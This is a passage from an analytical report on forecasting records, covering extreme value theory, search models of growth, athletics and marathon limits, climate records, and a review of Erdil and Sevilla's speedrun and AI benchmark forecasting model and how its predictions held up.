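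When results do not follow a Gumbel distribution, the order of the records can help distinguish drift from a growing number of attempts. If only the number of attempts grows, a record in one period does not change the chance of a record in the next, whatever the distribution. With drift, this is true only for Gumbel results. In the other cases that Franke and colleagues simulated, a record tended to make another less likely in the next period. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, later found both positive and negative correlations, depending on the tail. An analyst would therefore need to know the tail to interpret the sign, and would need a long series to detect it. If each period's result is the best of many thin-tailed attempts, the limit theorem makes it approximately Gumbel, leaving almost no correlation to detect.

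Results that set no record are more informative, because a drift raises the average result along with the best one, while extra attempts from the same distribution leave the average unchanged. Berdahl and colleagues use the New York City Marathon to show how much non-records can add. The course record fell by 15% in the first five years and by only another 5% over the next 40. But the times of the top 100 finishers bunched together in the early 1980s and then, from about 1983, became slower on average and more spread out. The equivalent for AI would be the scores of all released models, including those that never led a leaderboard.

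Records become more frequent when results become more varied, even if the average stays the same, so an analyst has to look at the spread as well as the average. Krug studied distributions whose width grows as a power of time. If results are exponentially distributed, the number of records after n results grows as (ln n)². If they are spread evenly over a widening range, it grows as √n, as in a random walk.

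### Search models of economic growth

Economists have used the same mathematics to explain technological progress. A firm adopts a new production method only if it is better than the current one, so the technology in use is a running maximum. In search models, research is a series of draws, and economists work out how many draws, from what kind of distribution, would produce the growth they observe.

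Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, began with the breeding of sugarcane. In their model, applied research consists of n trials per period, and a farmer adopts the best one if it beats the current yield y. Their main example has exponential yields with a minimum of θ and a mean of 1/λ above it. The expected gain in a period is then

(1/λ) × Σ (1/i) × [1 − (1 − e^(−λ(y − θ)))^i], summed over i from 1 to n.

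The gain shrinks as y rises, so if θ never changes, research eventually stops paying for itself. Basic research raises θ, so this early model includes drift as well as attempts.

If both kinds of research proceed at constant rates, yields eventually rise as fast as θ. The number of trials per period determines only how far the technology in use stays ahead of θ. For example, if λ is 1 and θ rises by 0.2 per period, the gap settles at about 3.2 with five trials per period and about 3.9 with ten. Doubling the trials raises yields once, by about 0.7, but doesn't change the long-run growth rate. Trials alone could sustain faster growth only if their number kept increasing.

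In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) reports that research employment in the United States had increased sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. He attributes this to inventions becoming harder to find as technology advances. In his model, an idea is patentable only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product, so each patent is a record. After K ideas, the chance that the next one is a record is about 1/K, so a steady flow of patents requires K to grow exponentially.

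Steady productivity growth also requires each patent to improve on the technology it replaces by the same percentage, on average. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), the working paper behind the article, shows that only a Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed one, has this property. The best of K draws then grows as K^ξ, so productivity grows at ξ times the growth rate of K. The model can reproduce the growth in research and productivity, but at moderate discount rates it then predicts more research spending than there was. With parameters that match the spending, industrial research explains only 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

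Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that steady exponential growth is possible without a heavy tail. He treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. N ingredients allow 2^N combinations, since each is either in or out, and N grows exponentially, so the number of draws grows much faster than in Kortum's model. This is fast enough to sustain exponential growth even with a thin tail. For example, the best of K = 2^N draws from an exponential distribution is proportional to ln K, which equals N ln 2, so productivity grows at the same rate as N.

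Jones derives this from a general theorem. The chance that the next draw beats the best of the first K is about 1/K multiplied by a random factor with mean 1, whatever the distribution. From this he works out how fast the number of draws must grow, for each type of tail, if the best result is to grow exponentially:

| Distribution | The best of K draws grows roughly as | Draws needed for exponential progress |
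|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto (the logarithm is heavy-tailed, with ξ = 1) | e^K | a constant number per year |
| Pareto | K^ξ | exponentially growing K |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | K growing as e^((at)²), for a constant a |
| Exponential | ln K | 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
| Normal | √(ln K) | 2^N, with N growing exponentially |
| Gompertz (often used for human lifespans) | ln(ln K) | faster than 2^N, with N growing exponentially |

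The same exponential progress is thus compatible with any of these tails, but the models differ in how often records should fall. The expected number of records per unit of time equals the growth rate of K. This rate is constant in Kortum's model but rises exponentially in Jones's, because improvements from a thin tail are small and it takes more and more of them to sustain the same growth.

Jones tests this prediction with counts of patents and publications. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. In 2019, however, they received 186,000. Legal reforms may have made patents easier to obtain, so Jones also uses a count of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. This count quadrupled between 1900 and 1980 and rose more than 20-fold over the whole century. Academic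 publications have grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970.

The evidence favours a rising flow of ideas, but less strongly than the totals suggest. The count of breakthrough patents was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, which is most of the period Kortum set out to explain. A patent is also a rough proxy for a record, because patent offices do not rank inventions on a single scale of productivity.

### Can anything contradict a search model?

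Erdil and Sevilla explain in an appendix why they forecast the size of record improvements without a search model. If a constant number of attempts per year came from a fixed distribution, each gap between records would be about e times as long as the last. If the fifth record arrived after one year, the tenth would typically arrive after around 150 years. In their data on speedruns and AI benchmarks, the gaps stay constant or lengthen slowly. They consider the difference too obvious to need a statistical test.

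Their objection to models with growing attempts is that such models can fit anything. It follows from Jones's theorem that this is right. Take any rising curve M(t) and any tail that extends far enough, and let the total number of attempts up to time t be

K(t) = 1 / P(X > M(t)).

The best result will then roughly follow the curve. For example, Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. An exponential tail with a mean of 0.55 would fit this estimate if total attempts grew 2.7-fold a year, and so would one with a mean of 0.2 if attempts grew almost 16-fold a year. A normal distribution would also fit if the growth rate of attempts kept rising.

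Erdil and Sevilla apply this criticism to Jones. They read his 2^N combinations as an exponentially growing number of attempts, which would make the average gap between records constant. That is correct if N rises by a fixed amount each year, but in Jones's own model N grows exponentially, so the gaps shrink. The criticism still holds, because Jones can obtain either pattern by changing how fast N grows.

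The sizes of the records restrict the model somewhat, because in a fixed distribution the size of each improvement does not depend on how quickly the attempts arrived. Record number t lies near the level that a share e^(−t) of attempts would beat, so successive records show the shape of the tail. Erdil and Sevilla use this to find the distribution that would reproduce the shrinking improvements in their forecasting model. In one special case, the logarithms of the record times would have to come from a Gumbel distribution. However, fitting the tail to the sizes and the number of attempts to the dates leaves no data to test the model.

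The best reply is to count the attempts separately. Given n attempts, the fixed-distribution model predicts about ln n + 0.58 records, with no free parameters, whatever the tail and however fast the attempts came. A modest number of attempts can be enough to detect drift. In 100 attempts, a Gumbel drift of 0.1β per attempt produces about 12 records, more than three standard deviations above the 5.2 expected without drift.

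Evenson and Kislev give the number of seedlings tested per successful variety at a breeding station in Barbados. Between 1929 and 1939 the station ran an older programme of random crosses alongside a new one that crossed plants for chosen traits. The older programme tested about 13,000 seedlings for each successful variety. The new one tested 1,800 for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. Because both programmes ran in the same place and years, the sevenfold difference at the start is good evidence that the new crosses came from a better distribution. The rise from 1,800 to 2,700 is the slowdown that record theory predicts when breeders keep drawing from one distribution.

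Wider evidence also suggests that extra attempts are only part of the explanation. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) counts attempts in nine fields and finds that records accumulate faster than ln n but more slowly than n. Combinations can also be measured, at least roughly. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. This supports his view of how ideas arise, but it does not show that researchers effectively search all 2^N combinations. He replies that researchers can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves.

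For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as an attempt, which could be a released model, a training run or a private variant. Hidden attempts don't change the expected number of records if their number per release stays constant. For example, if every laboratory always publishes the best of 10 variants, the published scores are still i.i.d. draws, but from a higher distribution. If the number of variants grows from 10 to 20 to 40, the published scores tend to rise even though the variants are no better on average, and an analyst who counts only releases will mistake the extra attempts for better systems.

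## Records in sport and climate as a test of the methods

Athletics tests these methods better than AI does because officials have timed thousands of athletes over the same distances for decades, and some forecasts are now old enough to check. Extreme value estimates have held up in the 100 metres but done badly in the marathon, where shoes and training kept changing what runners could do.

### The fastest possible 100 metres

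In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (working paper 2006, journal article 2008), Einmahl and Magnus estimated the best possible result in each of 28 events. They used the personal bests of top athletes, one per person, rather than the history of the record, and treated them as i.i.d. draws. They worked with speeds, so that the limit is a maximum, and estimated an endpoint where ξ was negative. The estimates apply only under the knowledge, equipment and drug rules at the time.

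*Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) shows how short the extrapolation can be. It found ξ close to −0.2 for men. Speeds then lie almost on a straight line when plotted against rank to the power 0.2, and the line's value at rank zero is the limit. The thousandth-fastest time sits at about 4 on this axis and the fastest at 1, so the line runs through about 3 units of data and has to be extended by only 1 more to reach the limit.

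Between these two studies, Einmahl and Smeets published an update, *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (2011), which Smeets described in AFP's *Bolt dream of 9.4sec mark is possible* (2012). Gruisen also wrote an undergraduate thesis, *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (2017), in this period.

| Estimate | Male athletes | Limit, men (seconds) | Limit, women (seconds) | 95% uncertainty, men |
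|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | 970 | 9.29 | 10.11 | |
| Einmahl and Smeets | 762 | 9.51 | 10.33 | |
| Update reported by AFP | 1,034 | 9.36 | | |
| Gruisen | 1,217 | 9.55 | 10.29 | 9.50 to 9.58 |
| Einmahl and He | 5,618 | 9.56 | 10.34 | no lower than 9.49 |

The men's record is still the 9.58 seconds that Usain Bolt ran in 2009, according to Associated Press' *A look at some notable milestones achieved in world athletics* (2026). Einmahl and Smeets used times up to June 2008, so his run tested their limit, and he came within 0.07 seconds of it without passing it. The women's limit estimated by Einmahl and He passes a similar test with an earlier race. Their data start in 1991 and contain nothing faster than 10.54, but their limit allows for the 10.49 that Florence Griffith Joyner ran in 1988.

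These tests are weak, though, because a far too generous limit would also pass them. No runner has beaten either the 9.29 seconds from Einmahl and Magnus or the 9.56. The men's estimates also differed by up to 0.27 seconds between studies, which is more than the record has improved since 2005. Einmahl and He got a narrower range by using up to five annual best times per athlete (25,244 in total) and allowing each athlete a different limit. When the same few people reliably produce the fastest times, the number of results above a threshold varies less than in i.i.d. data, and this reduced the variance by about 35%.

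### Limits that athletes have passed

The method did worse on the men's marathon. Einmahl and Magnus concluded from the personal bests of 1,546 men that runners could improve the record by at most 49 seconds, according to Tilburg University, their employer. That put the limit at 2:04:06, but Haile Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in September 2008, the year the journal article appeared.

Einmahl and Magnus also rated how hard each record would be to beat. Their rating is e^(−Q), where Q is the expected number of better results in a new sample of the same size, so it is roughly the probability that such a sample contains none. The two highest ratings, as Gruisen reprints them, were 0.98 for the women's javelin and 0.95 for the men's marathon. Taken literally, these ratings mean that a new generation of athletes had a 2% chance of beating the first record and a 5% chance of beating the second, but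 athletes broke both in 2008.

Gruisen repeated the exercise with data up to May 2017. He estimated the limit for the women's 100-metre hurdles at 12.09 seconds. Masai Russell ran exactly that time in August 2026, and World Athletics has since ratified it as a record. He estimated the limit for the women's marathon at 2:15:17, with a 95% interval from 2:12:57 to 2:17:38. The fastest time is now 2:09:56, according to Marathon Handbook's *Fastest Marathon Time*, which is three minutes faster than the lower end of that interval.

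Defenders of the method can fairly reply that these limits held only for the conditions of their day. But that reply makes the estimates hard to refute, and a forecaster predicting next year would still need to know whether current conditions will last.

### Straight lines through winning times

Trend lines have the opposite fault, since they allow for improvement but have no limit. In 2004 Tatem and colleagues fitted straight lines to the winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The women's line fell faster than the men's, and the two would cross in 2156. Scientific American reported that the margin of error ran from 2064 to 2788 and that Tatem regarded the study as a purely academic exercise.

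In the best-known objection, Kenneth Rice pointed out that if the women's line continues, a sprinter will finish in less than zero seconds in about 2636. Calling Bullshit, a teaching site about misleading statistics, presents his letter as a model example of reductio ad absurdum. Another reader objected that the lines were fitted to one result per Olympics, when the ten best times of every year would have supplied 40 times as much data.

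The lines did well in the short run. For 2008 they predicted 9.73 ± 0.14 seconds in the men's final and 10.57 ± 0.23 in the women's, and the winning times of 9.69 and 10.78 fell within those margins. By 2024 the lines had dropped to about 9.55 and 10.30, while the winners ran 9.79 and 10.72. The forecasts were clearly too fast twenty years after publication, long before they became absurd.

### The first official marathon under two hours

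On 26 April 2026 Sabastian Sawe won the London Marathon in 1:59:30, the first time under two hours in a race that counts for records. World Athletics confirmed this in July in *Ratified*. Forecasters had been predicting a sub-two-hour marathon for years. *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (Arderiu and de Fondeville, 2021) made the most detailed forecast and also reports the earlier ones by Joyner and colleagues and by Angus.

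| Forecast | Data | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus (2008) | 1,546 personal bests | Limit of 2:04:06 | Failed the same year |
| Joyner and colleagues (2011) | Records since the late 1920s | Between 2021 and 2036 | Held |
| Gruisen (2017) | 2,223 personal bests | Limit of 1:59:55 (1:57:00 to 2:02:09) | Sawe passed the estimate but stayed inside the interval |
| Angus (2019) | 26 records since 1950 | 10% chance by 2032 | Happened much earlier than expected |
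| Arderiu and de Fondeville (2021) | 200 fastest times, 2001–2019 | 10% chance before 2025, 50% before 2028 | Close |

Joyner and colleagues were right about the two-hour marathon, but they allowed a 15-year window. Angus's 10% probability now looks too low, though one event does not refute it. Arderiu and de Fondeville, who expected the barrier to fall in 2027, did best among those who gave probabilities.

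A simple trend line would have done as well. The record fell from 2:04:55 in September 2003 to 2:01:39 in September 2018, or about 13 seconds a year. Extending that line reaches two hours in April 2026, the month it happened. This is partly luck, because a line that starts from the 2014 record reaches two hours in late 2023. But the extreme value model had no clear advantage in predicting the date, although it also gave a probability for each year.

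The correct forecast for the first marathon under two hours also depends on whether unofficial runs count. Eliud Kipchoge ran the distance in 1:59:40 in 2019, with rotating pacemakers who sheltered him from the wind, but officials did not recognise the time. The first run under two hours in an official race came more than six years later.

### What the shoes did to the model

In 2017 Nike released a racing shoe with a light, springy foam sole and a curved carbon-fibre plate. Laboratory tests found that it cut the energy cost of running by about 4%, which should make a runner 2% to 3% faster. Times before and after its spread therefore came from different distributions. Arderiu and de Fondeville allowed for this in the location of their model:

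μ(t) = μ0 + βt + γs(t)

Here β is the steady yearly improvement, and s(t) is 0 before 2018, when few elite runners had the shoes, and 1 from 2018 on. The scale can also change with time, but ξ is fixed. They estimated that the shoes raised the chance of a new men's marathon record in 2021 by about 10 percentage points.

The same model did much worse in other events. Its limit for the men's half marathon in 2025 was 57:08, falling by about three seconds a year, but Yomif Kejelcha ran 56:51 in August 2026. For the women's marathon, it gave an expected wait of 15 years for the next record and a limit of 2:12:55 in 2025, a time that women had already beaten by three minutes in 2024. The model had only two seasons of data on the new shoes, and its trend for women was almost flat. It also treated the shoes as a single step, which left no room for later designs or other changes. Delayed Gratification's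 *A matter of time* describes a scientific adviser from a sports nutrition company collecting data on elite Kenyan marathon runners in training, and no shoe variable would capture an improvement from that source.

Fast times also come in clusters. Three men beat the old record of 2:00:35 in Sawe's race, two of them in under two hours. They ran the same course in the same weather and paced one another, so their times were far from independent.

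### Learning from years without a record

Bayesian record models, such as the one Sevilla and Lindbloom published in 2022, can use the years in which nobody set a record. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a range of possible values for the unknown quantities, weights each by how well it explains the data, and averages the resulting forecasts. In a record model, each record year can contribute the probability density of the new record, and every other year the probability that its best result fell short of the standing record.

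Suppose the yearly chance of a record is either one half or one quarter, and both are equally plausible at first. Four years without a record would have a probability of 6% in the first case and 32% in the second. After four such years, the weight on one quarter therefore rises to 83%, and the forecast for the fifth year falls from 37.5% to 29%. This method gives a probability for every future date rather than a single forecast line, but with only a few records, the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

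### Counting record temperatures

Climate researchers have used records to detect change rather than to predict the next extreme. In a stable climate, a given calendar day would have a 1/n chance of setting a heat record in year n of measurements. A weather station should therefore see about 12 such records (365/30) in its 30th year. Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, found an average of about 17 at European stations in 2005, the last year of a 30-year series, and attributed the extra five to warming.

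They also showed that the extra chance of a record is proportional to the warming per year, c, divided by the standard deviation of temperatures on that day, σ. For normally distributed temperatures and slow warming, the chance in year n is approximately

1/n + (c/σ) × m_n/2,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, or 2.04 for n = 30. Five extra records in 365 days therefore correspond to a drift of only about 1.3% of a standard deviation per year. In a single series this would be invisible. It raises the chance of a record in the thirtieth year from 3.3% to 4.7%, and an analyst would need roughly 700 independent series to distinguish the two with confidence. Neighbouring days and stations have similar weather, so the real number is larger, but thousands of daily series are available. The correlation does not bias the expected count of 12, because expected values add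 up whether or not the series are independent.

Predicting the size of future extremes also requires tying the distribution to something measurable, as the Danish sea-level model described earlier does with mean sea level. A stationary model would leave out the extra flood risk from a rising sea. Mean sea level is a useful covariate because climate scientists can forecast it separately and its link to the extremes has a physical explanation. The shoe variable in the marathon also had an explanation, but nobody could have included it in a forecast before the shoes existed.

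### Which of these conditions AI benchmarks meet

The methods worked best when there were thousands of comparable results, the quantity measured stayed the same, and its distribution changed slowly. AI benchmarks fall well short of these conditions. The audit of Chatbot Arena by Singh and colleagues covered 243 models, fewer than a twentieth of the number of male sprinters in the latest 100-metre study. Benchmarks also saturate, and each replacement has different tasks, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

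Drift is the larger problem. European temperatures drifted by about a hundredth of their standard deviation a year. On Ho and colleagues' common scale, the AI frontier moves each year by nearly three times the gap between the best and tenth-best models. These comparisons use different measures of spread, but the difference in drift is too large for that to matter. Pooling several years of AI results to get a bigger sample would mix distributions that barely overlap.

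There is also a good physical reason to expect a limit on human running speed, since muscles can produce only so much force. A benchmark has a known limit of 100%, but that is a limit of the test rather than of the systems. For open-ended measures such as the time horizon, no comparable argument shows a limit near current results, so the fitted ξ would be almost the only evidence for an estimated endpoint.

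AI has promising covariates, such as training computation, which is measurable and which developers plan in advance. Zhang and colleagues have already used it to predict a high quantile of scores. It could serve the same purpose as mean sea level in the Danish case, as long as the relationship between computation and capability stays stable. A new training method can change that relationship as abruptly as the carbon-plated shoe changed the marathon.

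## Predicting the size of the next record: speedruns and machine learning benchmarks

AI benchmarks have very short series of results compared with athletics. Erdil and Sevilla found none with more than 14 successive records, so they developed their method on video-game speedruns, which have far more, and then applied it to AI. The method predicts the size of the next improvement from the number of records so far, without modelling the attempts behind them. As far as they know, theirs was the first article on forecasting machine learning benchmarks.

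### Why they began with speedruns

Speedrunners compete under agreed rules, and the website speedrun.com publishes their times. Every speedrun record is a time, whereas the AI results came in 318 metrics. From the site's 100 most popular games, Erdil and Sevilla took every category (a game played under one set of rules) with at least 50 records by October 2022, which gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records.

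Sevilla had already tried forecasting from dates in *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021). Extrapolating by date did no better than predicting no change, but extrapolating by each record's place in the sequence (its index) did better. This is probably because players put far more effort into a game in some months than in others, and the number of records tracks that effort better than the date does. However, a forecaster who uses the index to predict next year's record must also estimate how many records will have been set by then.

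### The model and a worked prediction

If R_t is the t-th record in category c, the model is

log log(R_t / R_(t+1)) = α_c + β_c log t + ε.

The inner logarithm measures the improvement, which for small improvements is close to the percentage drop in time. The outer logarithm turns a power law into a straight line, so a typical improvement is e^α × t^β. With β = −1, for example, the tenth improvement is typically a tenth as large as the first. The errors ε are i.i.d. normal.

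In this random effects model, each category has its own α and β, drawn from normal distributions that all categories share. Data from other games can therefore compensate for a category's short history.

For benchmarks, R_t is an error rate between 0 and 1, and a difference in logits replaces the logarithm of the ratio:

log(logit(R_t) − logit(R_(t+1))) = α_c + β log t + ε.

All benchmarks share one β here, because letting it vary did not improve the forecasts. The fitted values are −1.545 for the average α, −0.573 for β and 1.16 for the variance of ε. Suppose that the fifth record on an average benchmark is an error rate of 20%. The forecast for the sixth is then:

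1. The logarithm of the improvement is −1.545 − 0.573 × ln 5 = −2.467.
2. The improvement is e^(−2.467) = 0.085 logits.
3. The logit of 20% is −1.386, so the new logit is −1.471.
4. That corresponds to an error rate of 18.7%.

This is the median forecast. The standard deviation of ε is 1.08, so 95% of improvements should be within a factor of about eight of the median. The sixth record could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 19.8% to 11.0%.

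### Results on speedruns

Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of all 1,481 later improvements. They compared it with three other methods:

| Method | L2 error (%) | L1 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 3.33 | 0.77 |
| Random effects model | 3.20 | 0.59 |
| The same equation fitted to each category alone | 3.22 | 0.62 |
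| Moving average of recent improvements | 3.32 | 0.68 |

The L1 error is the average size of a miss. The L2 error is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. Compared with predicting no change, the random effects model reduces the L1 error by 23% but the L2 error by only 4%. The last two methods had an advantage because they could use every record up to the one they were predicting.

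The L2 gain is small because a few huge improvements account for most of the squared error. The errors reported for different starting points imply that records 11 to 20, a sixth of the forecasts, produced about 86% of the squared error from predicting no change. In a hypothetical set of 100 records, 99 each cut the time by 0.6% and one cuts it by 33%. A method that predicts 0.6% every time is exactly right in 99 cases, yet its L2 error is 3.24%, compared with 3.35% for predicting no change.

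Such a small gain can still be statistically significant because all the methods predict the same records. Comparing their errors record by record nearly cancels the huge misses and leaves a small but consistent difference. The model beat the no-change forecast in almost every case, and resampling the 1,481 forecasts gave a p-value below 0.00001, which is probably too small because the resampling treats forecasts for the same game as independent. The model's advantage over the moving average was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

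Predicting no change is also a weak baseline here, because every forecast concerned an improvement that did happen, so the no-change forecast was always wrong. A second test avoids this by predicting what the record will be in eight weeks, whether or not anyone breaks it. Erdil and Sevilla therefore added a simple model of the waits between records, which extrapolated the trend if waits were getting longer and otherwise drew at random from past waits. The L2 error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for no change, a much larger gain than in the first test. But every forecast started on the day of a record, which gives extra weight to periods when records fall often, and predicting no change does worst in those periods.

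### Results on machine learning benchmarks

The AI data came from Papers with Code, a public repository of research results. In November 2021 it yielded 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. For the main test, Erdil and Sevilla used the 254 benchmarks with at least four results, held back the last improvement on each and fitted the model to the rest, which averaged fewer than four improvements per benchmark.

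The model's L2 error was 16.9%, against 24.0% for predicting no change. The gain was much larger than for speedruns, probably because a typical benchmark record was a substantial improvement, so a few very large ones did not dominate the errors.

This test is less demanding than a real forecast. It again includes only improvements that happened, and it doesn't compare the model with a moving average or test predictions of timing. The held-back improvements were the last in each series, not the latest by date, so the model could learn from a 2021 result on one benchmark and then predict a 2018 result on another.

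The series were also too short to show how improvements shrink. An alternative model with exponential decay, in which each improvement is typically a fixed fraction of the one before, had an L2 error of 17.3%, slightly above the power law's 16.9%. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that benchmarks clearly have diminishing returns, but that their data were not enough to establish the form of the decline.

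### What the exponent implies about limits

Whether records approach a limit depends on the exponent β. Ignoring the random errors and treating t as continuous, the speedrun model gives

log R_T = log R_1 − A(T^(β+1) − 1)/(β + 1), where A = e^α.

If β is below −1, T^(β+1) shrinks towards zero and the record converges to R_1 × exp(A/(β + 1)), which is above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the sum of the improvements grows without limit and the record falls towards zero. The same rule holds for error rates in the logit version.

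When fitted to the first 50 records in each speedrun category, β averages −0.93 (95% confidence interval −1.01 to −0.86). The interval includes −1, so the data don't show whether a typical speedrun has a limit above zero, although every real game must have one. Fitting only the first ten records gives an average of −1.30 (−1.51 to −1.08). A forecaster with only those records would have confidently inferred a limit at about 64% of the first record time, which the 50-record fit doesn't support. Most of the AI series have even fewer than ten records.

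For benchmarks, β is −0.57, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.46. Erdil and Sevilla inferred that error rates were generally far from the lowest achievable. They expected improvements to shrink faster near the limit and saw no sign of that yet. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, says more bluntly that the benchmarks "aren't close to saturation".

The inference is weak, however. Under exponential decay the improvements always add up to a finite total, so the error rate settles above zero. The data could not distinguish exponential decay from a power law, so they could not rule out a nearby limit either. There is also a selection problem, because the model is fitted only to records. A stalled benchmark produces no new records and so adds nothing to the estimate of β. The slowdown would appear mainly in the waits between records, which the model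 of sizes leaves out.

### How often a record is ten times the usual size

The standard deviation of the errors is about 1 on a natural-log scale, so the largest improvement in a 95% range is roughly e^4, or 54, times the smallest. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that an improvement ten times the recent size should happen about once in fifty records. With the fitted standard deviation of 1.08, the figure is about one in 60. In the worked example, an improvement that large would cut the error rate from 20% to 9.7% in one step.

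The chance of a tenfold jump depends on what "recent size" means. The chance that an improvement is more than ten times the median improvement is one in 60. The chance that it is more than ten times the previous improvement is higher, about one in 15, because the previous one may have been unusually small. Even at one in 60, the 1,552 improvements in the data would include about 25 such jumps, so they are fairly common across the field even though they are rare on any one benchmark.

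As a check, they found that about 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of more than 7.4, as the normal distribution predicts. That is about five cases if they counted only the held-back improvements and about 20 if they counted the rest, so the data provide little evidence about even larger jumps.

For a rough historical comparison, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each added more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* notes that the researchers chose trends they thought might contain large jumps, so the rate of jumps in this sample is a loose upper bound on the rate for trends in general.

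The model also leaves out lasting changes of pace, because too few of the 25 speedrun categories had one for Erdil and Sevilla to model them. Such changes may be more common in AI benchmarks. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 record curves by shape and found that 241 were nearly flat before a sharp rise. If such bursts are that common, speedruns are of little use for predicting them.

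### What happened to the benchmarks after 2021

Ott and colleagues also used Papers with Code, but concluded that a large fraction of benchmarks had quickly approached saturation. Of their 1,079 curves, 460 rose steadily and 378 rose early and then levelled off. A curve may level off because the benchmark has reached its ceiling or because researchers have lost interest, but a study of record sizes would tend to miss this pattern in either case.

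Later results on the best-known benchmarks support their reading. ImageNet tests whether a system can name the object in a photograph. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, the best accuracy was 91.0% in 2022, only 0.1 percentage points higher than a year before. Under the model, even a fifteenth record would typically have cut the error rate from 9.1% to 8.7%, about four times the actual gain that year. OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet* lists results up to November 2024, and the highest is still the 91.0% from May 2022.

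ImageNet was already near its practical limit. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that many of its labels are wrong or ambiguous, and that the best models exceed 95% accuracy under newer labels and marking rules. Much of the remaining 9% error therefore came from the test.

Language benchmarks of the same generation fared similarly. The best score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, reached 91.3 in 2022, 1.5 points above the human baseline. Stanford HAI dropped the reading test SQuAD from its report because nobody had set a new record. Across the benchmarks it kept, the median improvement was 4% in the latest year and 42.4% since launch. Stanford HAI published *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* in April 2023, the same month as Erdil and Sevilla's paper. A year later, its *AI Index Report 2024* listed ImageNet, SQuAD and SuperGLUE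 as saturated.

Some benchmarks did have room for higher scores. The best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was only 75.2% in 2022. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and classed one as saturated when its five best models were too close to tell apart reliably. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, so nearly half still separated the best models. The saturated share of all older tests is probably higher, because the study included only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, which abandoned tests lack.

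The claim that benchmarks were far from saturation was therefore wrong as a general statement. It held for some newer tests, but several of the most prominent ones had almost stopped improving by the time the paper appeared. The finding that improvements shrink as records accumulate has held up better, and the model would be worth refitting to records set since 2021. According to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, the repository closed in July 2025, so this would require data from elsewhere.

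## Predicting the wait for the next record: evidence from nine fields

Erdil and Sevilla could predict how large the next record would be, but had only a rough model of when it would come. The largest study of the timing is *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), in which Yin and Wang analysed 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields. They found that records come in clusters separated by long plateaus. The time since the last record therefore helps forecast the near future, but the number of records over a longer period remains very uncertain.

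### Attempts instead of dates

Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and ignore the calendar. After n attempts they measure three quantities:

- S_n, the number of records so far
- Q_n, the number of attempts since the last record
- W_n, the number of attempts until the next one

In the first section's invented series of ten scores, the records came at releases 1, 3, 6 and 10. After eight releases, S is 3, and Q and W are both 2.

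| Field and source | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science (Kaggle) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Data science (TopCoder) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| Structural biology (Protein Data Bank) | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| Theoretical computer science (Matlab contests) | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
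| Computational biomedicine (DREAM) | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| AI (Papers with Code) | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Kaggle, a site that hosts data science contests, supplies 85% of the attempts, and AI supplies 0.15%. The AI results come from the same repository that Erdil and Sevilla used, and with 27 results per task they provide little evidence about long plateaus. They are also all published, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that beats the state of the art, so the true waits, counting unpublished attempts, are probably longer.

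### Three patterns in the waits

The first pattern is that waits are heavy-tailed. The chance of a wait of length w falls roughly as w^(−γ), and Yin and Wang put γ between 2 and 3. A wait of more than 1,000 attempts is then only 10 to 100 times rarer than one of more than 100. In this range, waits have a finite mean but infinite variance, so a few very long waits contain most of the attempts.

Waits between records in i.i.d. draws also follow a power law, with γ equal to 2, so heavy tails are not evidence of anything unusual.

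The second pattern is that the record count grows faster than the ln n of i.i.d. draws but more slowly than n. The third is that Q and W, which are independent in i.i.d. draws, are positively correlated. The longer ago the last record was set, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be. Record counts also vary much more between tasks than counts of independent events would, with a variance that grows roughly as the square of the mean.

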